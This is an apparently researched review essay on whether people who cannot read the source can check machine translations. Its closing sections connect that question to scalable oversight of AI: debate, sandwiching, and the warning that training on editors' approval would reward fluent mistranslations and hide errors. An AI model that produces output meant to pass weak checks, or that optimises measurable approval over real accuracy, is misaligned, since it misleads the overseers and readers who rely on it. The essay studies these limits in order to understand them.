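People's trust in a translation depends on more than its fluency. In *Machine Translation Believability*, Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) showed 63 professional translators neural translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean, at first without the source. The translators rated each translation's fluency and how likely they thought it was to match the source, then saw the source and judged adequacy.

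Believability correlated very closely with fluency (0.94) and less closely with adequacy (0.73). It was still a slightly better guide to adequacy than fluency was (0.69), probably because readers judging believability also considered whether a sentence made sense. They could reject a grammatical sentence such as "my son is the vending machine".

Monolingual post-editors were more vulnerable to errors that fitted the subject. In one talk, the speaker had lost film negatives in a fire, but a film called *Sputnik* survived because its negative was elsewhere. One translation said that "putnik" was an interactive film, which was believable in a talk about films but lost the point of the sentence.

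About 22% of the inadequate translations were believable. Martindale and colleagues called a translation inadequate if it scored below the annotator's own average, so roughly half had to count as inadequate however good the systems were, and the 22% is not an error rate. The systems were also chosen because they were likely to produce misleading output. Still, professional translators, reading in context and without hurrying, could not reliably recognise a poor translation from the English alone.

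### A larger share or a larger number?

Neural systems can have a larger share of hidden errors without producing more of them, because they make fewer errors overall. The evidence for a larger share is fairly strong. In the Dutch study, the share of omissions that were hidden tripled, and translators' reports also suggest an increase. But none of these studies measured the visibility of every type of error in both statistical and neural output. Popović's 30% can't show whether the share rose, because there was no statistical system for comparison.

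The evidence that neural systems made more hidden errors depends on the text. On material unlike the training data, they produced more translations that were fluent but inadequate (35% against 4% in Müller's study). On ordinary text, the Dutch study found more hidden omissions, but accuracy errors overall fell by more than a third, so the total number of hidden errors may have risen or fallen.

In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) extend the warning about fluent errors to large language models. But the paper they cite for it, Ustaszewski (2019), is not evidence of how often current models make such errors.

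The number of hidden errors that reach the reader also depends on the editor, and the people in these experiments marked or rated translations but did not correct them. If an editor without the source had flagged every visible omission in the Dutch sentences, 26 omissions would have remained in the statistical version and 43 in the neural one. But the statistical output also contained many more garbled sentences, whose meaning an editor would have to guess, and Koponen and Salmi's students often turned such sentences into good Finnish with the wrong meaning. Because neural output requires fewer of these guesses, a reader could receive fewer hidden errors after editing even if the machine had produced more.

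## Editors and readers facing large language models, 2022 to 2026

Neural systems gave editors fewer garbled sentences to guess at, and large language models have continued the trend. The best machine output now outscores some professional translations. In part of the annual WMT contest, annotators mark the errors in the human reference translation as well as in each system's output. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report in *REBEAL* that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 the best system outscored it in all three pairs.

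In the 2025 WMT contest, annotators found at least one error in 42% of the human-translated segments for English to German, 32% for Japanese to Chinese and 19% for English to Spanish. The results show that the usual tests have become too easy, and the contest's organisers, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), subtitled their *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "Time to Stop Evaluating on ...". The results don't show that machines beat the best professionals, because a reference is only one translator's work.

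Translation quality still depends on the language. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026), bilingual annotators judged 80% of the English–Spanish samples correct but found the English–Urdu translations generally unfaithful to the English. The study was about mistakes in models' written reasoning, so its samples may not be typical of everyday output.

With fiction, readers can at least judge the English. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, gave 15 keen readers the openings of recent novels from France, Poland and Japan. Each opening was about 8,000 words long and came in two versions, the published translation and one that a set of AI agents had translated, reviewed and revised. After reading both, the readers identified the AI version 17 times out of 30, about as often as they would have by guessing.

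They still preferred the published version in 522 of 772 comparisons of short passages. They also marked poor wording in about 101 of every 1,000 words in the machine's version, compared with 43 in the published version. One example from the machine was "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". A monolingual editor could repair this because the meaning is clear and only the English is odd.

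The readers did not see the originals, so the experiment can't show how many hidden errors either version contained. In one passage, readers preferred the machine's "bento containers" to the published translation's "plastic containers". "Bento containers" is more vivid, but checking which was right would require the original.

### Students who left the source until last

People who can read the source don't always use it. For *Source or Target First?* (2022), Volkart, Girletti and colleagues had 20 translation students in Geneva correct a French or Italian translation of an English news article. DeepL, a neural system, had produced the translations in February 2020. Two professors had marked 52 errors in the French and 42 in the Italian.

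The editing program showed one side of each segment and hid the other behind a button. For half of the article, the students saw the English source first. They opened the translation after an average of 4.2 seconds, about long enough to read the English. For the other half, they saw the translation first and spent an average of 57.8 seconds on it before opening the English. Their reading speed and total editing time suggest that this was roughly half the time they spent on each segment. Screen recordings show that most of them began looking things up or editing before they had seen the English, and some edited the whole segment first.

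The students corrected only half of the marked errors: 50.5% when they saw the English first and 50.0% when they saw the translation first. Looking at the source too late therefore does not fully explain the errors they missed, although the true effect of seeing the English first could plausibly range from five percentage points worse to seven better. Students may have read the English without comparing it with the translation word by word. Some of the errors may also have been faults of French or Italian that the English would not have revealed.

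A company that pays for bilingual post-editing may therefore receive work that editors did partly without consulting the source. If so, giving editors access to the source is a weaker safeguard than the company might expect.

### A more idiomatic translation

*BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) followed up this result with a large language model. GPT-5 translated a 594-word British editorial about the future of the European Union into French twice, first with a prompt that simply asked for a translation, then with one that asked for varied, natural French without phrases copied from English. Twelve translation students, all native French speakers, each had 110 minutes to edit one of the two versions and could consult the English text.

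Two experienced translators had agreed on a list of errors in each version and later graded every student's changes. Readers can work out what happened to an average text from their published counts.

| Average per student | Literal version | Idiomatic version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the raw output | 31 | 24 |
| Left untouched | 15 | 17 |
| Changed but not fully corrected | 6 | 3 |
| Fully corrected | 10 | 4 |
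| New errors introduced | 6 | 2 |
| Errors in the finished text | 27 | 22 |

The students left 49% of the errors in the literal version untouched, close to the share in Geneva, and 71% of those in the idiomatic version. With only six students per version, a difference this consistent would occur by chance about one time in 25. The two versions contained different errors, so those in the idiomatic one may have been harder to correct.

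Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest that the natural French made the students too trusting. In the English, a war "has horrified European populations", but in the idiomatic French version it has shocked public opinion, with no mention of Europe. Three of the six students did not restore the missing word. An editor with no English would have had no reason to suspect the omission.

The finished texts based on the idiomatic version still had fewer errors, because that version had fewer to begin with and the students added fewer while editing it. But the count gives all errors equal weight, and the annotators considered some of those in the idiomatic version more serious.

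Nearly two hours of editing removed very few errors overall. The students also made about six improvements each to wording the annotators had not marked as wrong. They had little training in post-editing, and professionals might have done better. But the students could read the English source, and people who could not would probably have missed even more of the errors in meaning.

### Museum visitors and a lost item

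Most people who use machine translation only need to act on what they read, not edit it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied such people at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. There, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost in the museum. They read four short messages from her in Spanish, with English translations. Each message described a place she had been, and the visitors chose which of two pictures showed it. They then found out whether they were right.

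The first and last translations were correct. The second and third contained errors, and each visitor saw only one kind:

- Clumsy English that did not affect the choice of picture
- A change of meaning that did not affect the choice
- A change of meaning that pointed to the wrong picture

In one message, the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The English translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages." The correct picture showed a floor with writing on it, and the wrong one showed sticky notes on which people had written their favourite foreign words. Anyone relying on the English would naturally choose the notes.

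The visitors also rated each translation as correct, unclear or problematic. In the table, a group "noticed" a kind of error if it rated translations with that error reliably lower than correct ones.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Errors noticed | Chose worse when the translation was misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | None | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Clumsy English only | Yes |
| High | 36 | All three kinds | No clear difference |

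In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of choosing the right picture were about a ninth as high with a misleading translation as with a correct one. The type of error had no clear effect on how confident people felt about their choice.

Knowing some Spanish was therefore not enough to protect people from a misleading translation, even though they could see the Spanish message. This matters for post-editing because many people with some knowledge of a source language might think they could check a translation against the original.

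Visitors who knew no Spanish apparently did not notice even the clumsy English, although English speakers who had tested the material beforehand could. This result is less certain because only about 21 people with no Spanish saw each kind of error, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The group with good Spanish was even smaller, but its members noticed errors so often that the difference was still clear.

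Xiao and colleagues conclude that people without Spanish often relied on a bad translation because they had no way to assess it, not because they were sure it was right. After losing points to a misleading translation, visitors were more likely to report comparing the two texts, but comparing them did not help those who knew little Spanish.

The experience made people slightly warier of the system. On a five-point scale, their willingness to use it again averaged 3.00 after harmless changes of meaning, 2.90 after misleading ones and 2.81 after clumsy English. In the 2018 trust study, where participants had nothing at stake, a misleading translation had no significant effect on trust.

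### Aids for people who read only the source

Researchers have tried to warn people who read only one of the two languages about translation errors. Much of this work helps people who, unlike monolingual post-editors, can read the original but not the translation, such as doctors giving instructions to patients.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 English sentences from emergency department discharge instructions and decided whether to give patients Google's Chinese translation of each. They first decided without help. Then 30 saw a label from a program that estimates translation quality, and 35 saw the Chinese translated back into English.

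The physicians with quality labels made better decisions overall, after allowing for how confident they were, but those with back-translations were better at catching the most dangerous errors. Bilingual physicians had judged that nine of the translations carried a moderate to life-threatening risk, but the program gave only two of these its lowest label and rated two others as consistent with the English.

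*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) compared four aids in a study of 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. The participants read English sentences about Covid-19 and decided whether the Spanish translations were safe to share with a neighbour or needed review by a bilingual person. Each participant judged 20 translations, first alone and then with one of the aids.

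The newest aid was a table of questions and answers. A language model writes questions about the English source and answers them twice, once from the source and once from the translation after another system has translated it back into English. Colours show whether the answers match. If the syrup leaflet had been translated from English into French, one question might have been "Should you give this syrup to children with a fever?" The two answers would differ if the French had lost the "not".

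| Aid | Correct decisions | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 65% | 10% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69% | 13% |
| Back-translation | 72% | 7% |
| Questions and answers | 77% | 8% |

Half of the translations were safe to share, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. All the aids except the highlights clearly improved on the decisions people had made alone. The question table did better than the highlights and the explanations, but its lead over back-translation could be due to chance.

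The explanations led people to abandon correct decisions more often than the other aids did, yet people rated them just as helpful as back-translation and the question table. With most of the aids, people were also better at recognising good translations than at spotting bad ones, although spotting bad ones matters more for safety. However, the researchers had planted the errors, and natural ones might be easier or harder to spot.

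### Aids for people who read only the translation

These rankings may not hold for a monolingual post-editor. Ki and colleagues placed the highlights on the Spanish text, which their users could not read. A monolingual post-editor could read the highlighted words, judge whether they make sense and look for alternatives. Back-translation would be useless to this editor because it produces text in the source language, which they can't read.

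Ki and colleagues suggest that the question table would need a second version of the source in the reader's own language. The table would then, in effect, compare two machine translations of the same text. Schwartz's expert, who saw three translations, had a similar advantage. But if both versions came from the same system, they might contain the same mistake, in which case the answers would match.

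One experiment did test people who read the target language. For *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Han, Balepur and colleagues recruited 45 people online to read English translations of French recordings, produced by Whisper, a speech recognition and translation system. Participants could also play the recordings. For each of 16 passages, they chose which sentences to send for professional retranslation. A program then tried to answer a question using the resulting text.

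This resembles triage, although the participants edited nothing. They earned up to 12 points when the program answered correctly, minus a deduction for each sentence they had sent. They lost six points if an error they had missed led to a wrong answer. The program would have answered only five of the 16 questions correctly from the raw translations. With the participants' choices, it answered about 11 (roughly 68%).

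People with fluent or intermediate French got better at choosing as they went along. The 13 with basic French did not improve, and increasingly avoided the penalty by sending extra sentences, which wasted retranslations. Participants learned most readily from incomplete or unnatural English and had most trouble with errors linked to the topic of the passage.

A third of the participants also saw Whisper's transcript of the French, and another third saw highlights on suspicious English words.

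| | No aid | Transcript | Highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, everyone | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| Average final score, everyone | 47 | 50 | 39 |
| Correct answers, basic French | 64% | 61% | 69% |
| Average final score, basic French | 40 | 34 | 42 |

Han and colleagues conclude that highlights encourage over-reliance, because people sent too many of the marked sentences for retranslation. But the people with basic French, who are closest to monolingual editors, scored slightly better on average with highlights than without them on both measures. Only four or five of them were in each group, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

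The highlights were also better than a real editor could expect, because the program that made them compared the translation with a correct English version, which an editor who needs highlights would not have.

Error highlights have only modestly helped professionals who can read both languages. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) studied 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. None of the three kinds of highlight made editors consistently faster. Even highlights based on other translators' corrections differed only modestly from automatic ones.

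Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the translations, including reversed statements and wrong numbers, and all three kinds of highlight marked most of them. This result is more encouraging for monolingual editing, because a monolingual editor has no other warning of an error like the missing "not" in the syrup leaflet. A highlight would give the editor a reason to send the sentence to a bilingual, though it would not supply the right wording.

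Wrong names may be harder for automatic highlighting to catch. In all three studies, at least some of the highlights came from versions of xCOMET, which can also score whole translations. When Kim and colleagues put wrong names into reference translations, xCOMET gave the translation it was scoring a higher score in 27% of cases. They tested its scores rather than its highlights, but an editor should probably not assume that an unmarked name has been checked.

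An editor could also give both texts to a large language model and ask it to list the errors. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), models agree with human annotators on some tasks as well as the humans agree with one another, but agreement varies considerably with the language pair and type of text and is sometimes low. A model's warning may therefore be about as useful as one human annotator's opinion, which is still far more help than an editor who cannot read the source would otherwise have. The editor would still have to decide which warnings to act on.

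### Practice without a controlled test

Publishers and authors are already using AI translation. Ferstler and colleagues mention Amazon's Kindle Translate, for self-publishing authors, and GlobeScribe, which markets its service to smaller publishers. The Dutch publisher Veen Bosch & Keuning has announced AI-assisted translation, and Japan's Shogakukan has released an app with AI-assisted translations of light novels for North American readers.

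These services could involve people who know only the source language or only the target language. An author who publishes a book in a language they can't read is in the same position as Mehandru's physicians. An American editor who polished a translated light novel without knowing Japanese would be a monolingual post-editor. Ferstler and colleagues do not say who checks the translations, so their examples are not evidence that any of these companies works this way.

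No controlled experiment seems to have measured how well people can edit a large language model's translations without access to the source. In 2025 Ki and colleagues left even testing their aids on people who read only the translation to future work. Han's participants worked under nearly those conditions, but they chose sentences without editing them, and a speech system produced the translations. Scourneau and De Faria Pires's students edited output from a large language model, but they could read the English source. A publisher that wanted to use monolingual editors would therefore have to measure for itself how many of the sentences they approved had the wrong meaning.

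## What can be checked without the knowledge to produce it, 2019 to 2026

A publisher whose editors see only the translation would probably find some wrong sentences among those they had approved, however good the editors were. Different source texts can produce the same translation, and the editors can't tell which one it came from. Basic probability theory gives an upper limit on how often even a perfect editor could be right.

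### The limit on guessing

Call the machine's output T, the context C and the meaning of the source M. The context covers the surrounding text and whatever the editor knows. P(M | T, C) is the probability of a particular meaning, given that output in that context. An ideal editor picks the most probable meaning every time, so an editor's chance of being right is at most:

the average, over all outputs and contexts, of the largest P(M | T, C)

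Suppose a system has produced "Give this syrup to children who have a fever" for 100 different French leaflets. The translation is correct in 95 of them, and in the other five the system dropped a "not". An editor who cannot see the French does best by accepting the sentence every time, and is right 95% of the time. For the garbled output "children who of it are the", suppose the French means a fever 40% of the time, and a cough or an allergy less often. The editor's best guess is then "fever", which is right 40% of the time. An editor who saw only these two outputs, equally often, could be right at most 67.5% of the time.

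An extra clue about the source can raise the limit but never lower it, because an ideal editor could ignore the clue. A dictionary entry for *fièvre* would raise the limit for the garbled clause from 40% to nearly 100%. Real editors fall short of the limit, and clues can mislead them, as when an editor in the Pittsburgh experiment wrongly described a toy company's spokeswoman as a vice president.

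Subject knowledge works the same way. Suppose a pharmacist knows that six of the 100 syrups are unsafe for feverish children, including the five whose leaflets lost the "not". The pharmacist could reverse the sentence in those six leaflets, which would make 99 of the 100 correct instead of 95. If the pharmacist flagged the six instead and approved the other 94, none of the approved leaflets would contain an error.

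Better style does not raise the limit. When an editor polishes a sentence, the new wording depends only on the old wording and what the editor already knew, so it contains no new information about the source. Polishing can even lower the limit for the next reader, as when the Finnish students changed "quite a decade" to "a decade". A better machine can raise the limit only if its output follows the source more closely.

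### Fewer errors caught, but a safer text

A reader also can't judge from the limit how safe the approved text is, because that depends on how many errors the machine made. In the following invented example, an editor checks 1,000 sentences from each of two systems, flags every visible error for a bilingual and accepts the rest.

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentences | 400 | 50 |
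| Visible, so flagged | 320 (80%) | 20 (40%) |
| Hidden, so accepted | 80 | 30 |
| All accepted sentences | 680 | 980 |
| Share of accepted sentences that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

Checking by the editor cuts the error rate from 40% to 12% with the older system, but only from 5% to 3% with the newer one. The editor catches a much smaller share of the newer system's errors, yet the error rate in the accepted text is a quarter of what it was. Since the editor now removes far fewer errors, a company might reasonably ask whether checking is worth an editor's time.

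The newer system's advantage would be larger if the editor tried to repair visible errors instead of flagging them. If 60% of repairs failed, as in Koponen and Salmi's experiment, the older system's text would have 272 wrong sentences in 1,000, and the newer system's would have 42.

But the newer system is safer only while it makes far fewer errors. If it got 182 sentences wrong and 40% of those errors were visible, its accepted text would be no safer than the older system's. That could happen with text unlike its training data, on which the neural system tested by Müller and colleagues did badly. A company that translated five times as much text because the newer system was cheap would also publish more hidden errors, 150 instead of 80.

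### Programs that read only the translation

A program can also do monolingual post-editing. In *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases* (2019), Freitag, Caswell and Roy at Google built automatic post-editing (APE) programs for German, French and Romanian. For the German one, they took news sentences written in German, machine-translated them into English and back, and trained the program to recover the original sentences from the results. It could then correct German machine translations without seeing the English.

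In effect, the program learned to predict which German sentence a piece of machine German most probably came from. In one raw translation, attackers beat their victim with a *Club*, which in German means an association. The program changed this to *Schlagstock*, a truncheon. In another, Obama "obtained" Netanyahu, and the program changed the verb to one used for receiving a guest. The rest of each sentence shows that the word is wrong, so a careful German reader could have made the same corrections.

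The program had an advantage over that reader. The round-trip translation systems had been trained on texts in both languages, so the program could learn from their output which mistakes translation from English tends to cause. Nitzke's translators had a similar advantage, since they could guess the English behind a strange German word.

Crowd workers then rated the German for fluency and checked whether it contradicted the English. For texts first written in English, which is the realistic case, the share of translations with no contradiction rose by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, depending on the system and the test set. This closed 4% to 26% of the gap to the human translations. Even these gains may be overstated, because a translation can leave out a clause without contradicting the English.

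Other programs estimate the quality of a translation, and should do so by comparing it with the source. In *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) tested whether these programs do. They trained a program to predict how much professionals would change each translation, then trained it again without the source sentences. Across eight datasets, the version without the source kept between 77% and 100% of the full version's correlation with the actual amount of editing. The full version also gave high scores to fluent translations paired with unrelated source sentences.

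The data were part of the problem. In the English-German set, which came from software manuals, 37% of the translations contained a double quotation mark, and nearly three-quarters of those needed little or no editing. A program could do well just by looking for quotation marks. Counting edited words also gives little weight to an error like a missing "not". In Sun and colleagues' new dataset, one Chinese translation had "statue" where the English had "figurehead". An editor would need to change only one word, but annotators gave the translation 24 out of 100.

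More recent programs rely more on the source when they score a translation. Gain and colleagues took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. A wrong source should lower the score more than a wrong reference. The average score from COMET, a widely used program, fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the wrong source and to 0.45 with the wrong reference. The score from xCOMET-XXL fell from 0.85 to 0.44 with the wrong source, but it still fell further, to 0.24, with the wrong reference.

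Language models can have the same weakness when they act as judges. *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) found that they made good use of a reference but had trouble using the source. Gain and colleagues report that, in one of its tests, GPT-3.5 ranked translation systems slightly less accurately with both the source and the reference (87.6%) than with the reference alone (89.1%). That model is long out of date, and current ones may do better. A company that wanted a program to stand in for a bilingual could cheaply test whether it uses the source by giving it good translations with the wrong source, or with a "not" removed, and seeing whether the scores fall.

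### Why a proof is easier to check

Some work is much easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 are right. Similarly, a formal proof contains everything needed to check it. It sets out every step in a strict notation, so a program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, even if neither the program nor the person running it could have found the proof.

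A translation's adequacy can't be checked from the translation alone, because adequacy depends on how the translation relates to the source. The same English sentence can correctly translate one French sentence and seriously mistranslate another. Gain and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous source sentence, "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected," in which the proposal could be either man's. A translation that makes it Mohan's reads well but removes the ambiguity.

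A program can check a formal proof, but it can't check whether the theorem, as written in the notation, matches the claim the mathematician intended. Someone has to compare the two, as they would a translation and its source. The theorem statement is usually far shorter than the proof, whereas a translation needs this comparison for every sentence.

Checking a translation still takes less skill than producing one. A person who reads both languages but writes clumsy English could easily find the missing "not" in the syrup leaflet. The monolingual editor writes well but can't make this check, because it requires reading the source language.

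### Translating Klingon without a bilingual

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used translation to illustrate a general difficulty in getting AI systems to do what people intend. His post *unsupervised translation as a safety problem* describes a hypothetical language model trained on plenty of English and Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, but no translations between them, in a world where nobody speaks both. The model becomes fluent in each language, so it has presumably learned a good deal about what Klingon words mean. Christiano asks how anyone could train it to explain those meanings as well as it can.

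The usual method is to have people compare two answers and reward the better one, but someone who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two explanations is better. In another method, called debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. Christiano imagines one model claiming that *qapla* means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". To settle this, they would have to combine weak evidence from many phrases, and they could interpret each phrase only after agreeing about its other words.

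Christiano's "vague hope" was to train a second model to explain Klingon phrases to a person, who would use the explanations to predict the next word of a Klingon text. Training would reward explanations that led to good predictions. The person could then use the same model to judge translations.

One reader replied that bad explanations could also lead to good predictions. For example, if the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could say so directly or hint at it with an invented story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Another reader suggested having the model write dictionaries and debaters argue over which of two was more useful for a random passage. The reply was that this is close to the helper model, but a dictionary captures too little, since a person using a Spanish-English dictionary is a mediocre translator.

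*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation for Understanding Animal Communication* makes a more optimistic argument, giving two conditions under which plausible English could identify a correct translator for whale sounds. There must be a good estimate of how likely any English sentence is to be a translation from whale, and most changes to a correct translation must make it implausible. The fuller account, *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), warns that finding the translator might take a lot of computation. It also says two beings might talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

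In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) propose a test in which a system translates each turn of a conversation separately, and the tester checks whether the English makes more sense in the original order than when shuffled. If the system were inventing its translations, the original order should make no more sense than any other. The test would be less informative for a system that sees the whole conversation, because the system could invent a coherent one.

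These methods judge a translator over a large amount of text, which is easier than judging a single sentence. A translator that always confused "give" with "do not give" would eventually produce nonsense, but one that dropped a single "not" from one leaflet would hardly affect the result of the shuffling test. The sentence would also still be plausible, so the second condition fails in the kind of case that a monolingual post-editor can't detect.

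### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed a way to study the same difficulty with existing models. In "sandwiching", researchers choose a task that a model could do better than one group of people but not as well as experts. The first group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only judge the result at the end. One of Cotra's examples was a model that translates between English and French, supervised by people who know only one of the languages.

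Koehn's 2010 experiment had a similar structure, with his students as the first group and professional translations in place of the experts. The main difference is that the students corrected sentences one by one, whereas Cotra wanted people to train the model to do the task well.

One reader gave an 80% probability that nobody would find a general solution to the sandwiching problem without major new ideas. The reader compared the problem to that of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but relies on a lawyer to write it, and usually gets a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law. Someone replied that the owner could study the relevant law for a year, which might work, but only by giving the checker much of the producer's knowledge.

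*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first sandwiching experiment. It used multiple-choice questions, some from specialist exams and others about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. Participants could question an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
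|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone, though Bowman and colleagues had excluded two of the ten participants for doing unusually well without help. How often people were confidently wrong matters more for triage. When the participants' combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong for 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the story questions.

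Access to the source may explain part of this difference. With the stories, participants could ask the assistant for a quotation and search for it in the text, but they had no equivalent check for a claim about medicine or law. The assistant made participants' confidence a better guide to their accuracy on the story questions and a worse one on the exam questions.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam results and found a simpler explanation for the participants' success. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the assistant alone, even if nobody could recognise a wrong answer. It would also help less as models improve, because people would know fewer things that the model doesn't. Participants who exchanged more than one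 message with the assistant were less likely to be right, but that may be because they asked more about the hardest questions.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with GPT-4. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people answered questions outside their expertise, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

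Sandwiching can also reproduce the opposite half of the translation problem, in which people know the intended meaning, at least roughly, but can't reliably judge the machine's version of it. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users who are not software experts guide a model towards a document describing what they want, and an expert judges how well it matches their intentions. These users resemble the physicians who gave patients Chinese instructions.

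### When partial knowledge is enough

Whether a checker needs the translator's knowledge depends on what the check must establish. Only someone who can read the source can confirm that a particular sentence is translated correctly, unless the context rules out every other meaning. That person needs to understand the source but doesn't need to be able to translate it.

Many users need a low error rate rather than certification of every sentence. A checker with partial knowledge can sometimes achieve this by passing difficult cases to someone who knows more, as Schwartz's expert did with the French article. If a bilingual checked 300 randomly chosen approved sentences and found no errors, a company could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. That might be good enough for a long internal report, but not for the syrup leaflet, which is short enough for a bilingual to check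 in full.

The measured rate holds only for similar texts, systems and editors. It would be especially unreliable if a developer used the editors' approval to train the system, because training would reward a fluent mistranslation as much as a correct translation. In the worst case, the older system's 320 visible errors in the invented example would all become hidden, and the editor would approve all 1,000 sentences, including the 400 that are wrong.

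Passing on difficult cases also requires available experts, and experts in Pali are scarce. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* points out that most programs for estimating translation quality were trained on modern languages with established test data, which Pali lacks. The tools for deciding which translations an expert should see are therefore least proven for languages like Pali, where experts are hardest to find.

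There is no expert in Klingon, and Christiano expected that there would eventually be none in much of what AI systems learn. If a model recommended a business plan based on patterns no human had noticed, hiring someone more knowledgeable to check it would not help. The user could follow the plan and see whether it made money, but Christiano thought this dangerous as a general method, because systems judged only on measurable results tend to neglect what people value but can't measure.
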